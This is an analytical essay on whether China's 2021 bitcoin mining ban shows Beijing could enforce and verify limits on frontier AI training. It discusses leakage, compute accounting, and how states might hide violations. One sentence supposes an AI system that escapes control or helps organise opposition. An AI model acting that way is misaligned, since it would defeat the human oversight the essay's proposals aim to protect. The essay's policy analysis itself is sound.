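The US and Chinese governments are discussing AI risks but have announced no limit on compute. In late September 2026 they set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel requires each country to first make its own companies report serious incidents.

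Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails but did not explain what they would require. Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Beijing's willingness to enforce a shared limit was therefore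 still untested in late 2026, partly because Washington was not offering one.

### Commanding companies instead of miners

The mining ban is good evidence that Beijing can carry out its decisions, but much weaker evidence that it would be willing to limit AI, because the ban sacrificed only 0.03% of output. A leadership that accepts such a loss to remove an industry it distrusts may still refuse to slow one that its five-year plan promotes. Even for mining, Sichuan's government resisted for four weeks to protect its hydropower sales.

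AI companies are arguably easier to command than miners were, because they are few and well known, need the state's approval for public services, and get some of their money from state-owned investors. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Chinese regulators already have the authority and staff they would need. Companies must filter their training data and test models extensively before release to prevent politically forbidden answers. According to the essay, if officials can make companies test for 31 censorship risks, they can also make them test for catastrophic risks.

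The events in Sichuan support this reply on Beijing's ability to enforce limits, since the registered mines closed quickly while small miners with no public profile kept going. But the censorship rules, like the mining ban, are weak evidence of Beijing's willingness to limit AI, because they serve an aim the Party already holds. They also apply to a model's public output, so a company could obey all of them while training a larger model that it never released.

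State ownership can also make enforcement harder. Fuzhou's most powerful official protected a mine from inspectors because he counted it as a political achievement. An AI company with state investors, provincial government support and perhaps a military customer would have better protection than Lin Qingxing's company had. Hu compares local officials and entrepreneurs in Chinese technology with coastal merchants under the Ming and Qing dynasties, who evaded bans on sea trade through smuggling and false identities while appearing to obey. The comparison is loose, but it describes how the Fuzhou mine survived.

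Beijing could still decide that a limit served its interests. The mining ban shows that it will act against a technology it sees as a danger to stability, and an AI system that escaped control or helped to organise opposition could look more dangerous than bitcoin did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that produced quick cooperation even between rivals. A limit on only the largest training runs would also sacrifice much less than closing the industry would. The 2021 notice similarly banned mining but protected blockchain services and cloud computing.

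### Lessons for AI

AI-governance writers seem to have made little use of the mining ban. The main proposals for verifying AI agreements take their precedents from arms control, and *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that work on treaty design rarely engages with how China enforces rules at home. George and colleagues come closest to drawing the comparison, but they are economists interested in energy and carbon. The arguments below are therefore reconstructions that apply to AI what economists and writers on cryptocurrency have concluded about mining.

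#### A fast shutdown

China shut down the world's largest cryptocurrency mining industry in about six weeks, which an optimist can cite as evidence that it could enforce limits on AI. *Lattice* (2026), a design for a new cryptocurrency, exaggerates the speed by stating that the ban removed about half of the world's hash rate "overnight". It also calls confiscating warehouses full of rigs straightforward. AI sites are larger and fewer, so Beijing could probably close them at least as quickly. The currency *Lattice* proposes is mined on personal laptops, and the paper claims that a state could not find the people doing this. Its designers have an interest in saying so, though China's trouble with small miners gives the claim some support.

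#### A leaky ban

A pessimist can point to the miners who returned. *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022) concluded from their return that outright bans are very hard to enforce, even for a country with China's grip on its economy. How much a leak matters depends on the purpose of the ban. If the aim is to save electricity, a ban that stops four-fifths of mining achieves four-fifths of its purpose:

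harm from mining = sum of all sites still running.

A limit on frontier training has a different aim, because one forbidden model might be enough to do the damage it is meant to prevent:

harm from training ≈ largest run that escapes.

If the limits were meant to prevent large training runs, a thousand hidden sites with a few chips each might matter less than one site the size of a large clandestine cryptocurrency mine, which could power about 15,000 H100s. Enforcement could miss many small sites and still succeed if their owners could not link them into one large run. But it could fail even after eliminating 99% of the prohibited compute if the rest were concentrated at one large site.

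#### Activity moving abroad

The ban also shows that one country acting alone pushes activity elsewhere. Ibañez and colleagues treat this as a case of carbon leakage, in which a rule in one place raises emissions in another. The usual measure is

leakage rate = increase abroad ÷ reduction at home.

A rate above 1 means the rule makes the total worse. The rate for the mining ban is about 0.4 on George and colleagues' corrected estimates, counting only the increase in American electricity use.

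According to Ibañez and colleagues, one condition that makes leakage likely is that customers cannot tell where a product came from. Bitcoin meets this condition, since a coin mined in Kazakhstan is identical to one mined in Sichuan. AI models are less interchangeable, and Chinese users need services that their own regulators have approved. Bitcoin also pays miners a fixed reward, so when Chinese miners shut down, their income went to the miners still running. AI has no such reward, so American AI companies would gain only the customers that a Chinese competitor lost.

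A Chinese company could still rent chips abroad. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, Global Times reported. Washington meant to hold China back, but such a rule would also help stop Chinese developers from escaping a limit at home. A limit that bound both countries would close off the two largest places to train. Miners faced no such joint restriction in 2021. Companies could still look for a third country willing to host them, as Kazakhstan hosted miners after China's ban.

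### How foreign governments could check

Outsiders could follow the mining ban without China's permission by using mining pools' records and the public ledger, which reveals the world's total hash rate. In December 2025, TheEnergyMag used pool data to correct the first claims about Xinjiang within days, but the data could not show whether officials had missed the mines there or tolerated them.

No such public total exists for AI training. Outsiders can study a model once its developer releases it, but a secret training run may leave no public trace. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that states may be unwilling to sign an agreement unless they can tell whether the others are keeping it.

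Proposals for verification therefore try to build a substitute for the ledger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the task into checking that declared computing follows the rules and making sure that there is no large undeclared computing. One of its methods resembles the hash-rate total. Inspectors would estimate from power meters and other sensors how much computing a site's chips had done, and compare the result with what the operator had declared:

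unexplained computing = estimated total − declared computing.

The comparison would have to be very accurate. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million AI chips to China without tracing them to a particular company. Even if inspectors could account for the work of those chips with an error of 2%, about the random error in a monthly estimate of hash rate, the equivalent of about 22,000 chips would remain unexplained. If each is as powerful as an H100, they could fill two of the smallest sites that satellites can reliably find.

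| What outsiders need to know | Source for bitcoin mining | Proposed source for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing | Blocks on the public ledger | Records of chips made and sold, with power meters and other sensors |
| Location | Internet addresses seen by pools | Chip registers, satellite images, power data |
| Type of work | Obvious from the machine | Logs kept by the chips, taps on network links, repeating declared work |
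| Concealment | Interviews and trade rumours | Whistleblowers, staff interviews, spies |

Most of the technical methods are not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that operators could probably evade the chip-based and sensor-based checks until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. An employee in China who reported a secret state project to foreigners would take an enormous risk.

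Many methods also need the help of the state being inspected. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites need no permission, while aircraft need access to airspace and power monitoring needs cooperation from electricity companies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that a government could instead obtain grid data through espionage, and use customs records to track key components. It also proposes that each side commit not to interfere with the other's satellites, as in the START nuclear treaties. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that AI chips may be in sensitive military facilities, where a government is least willing to admit foreign inspectors.

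*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher and colleagues for a coalition led by the United States and China, would address this by gathering AI chips into monitored facilities. If inspectors could not determine what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm they stayed off. Foreigners would know more about Chinese AI than they ever knew about Chinese mining, but only about the chips that Beijing had declared or others had found.

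Power companies, telecoms regulators and the police at least officially supported enforcement of the mining ban. If Beijing decided to break an AI agreement, the same bodies could help hide the violation by altering electricity records and keeping inspectors away. Beijing's control over companies would help it keep an agreement, but it would also help it cheat, since a few large firms can keep a secret on official orders more easily than thousands of miners could. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how China and the United States would check each other's domestic enforcement.
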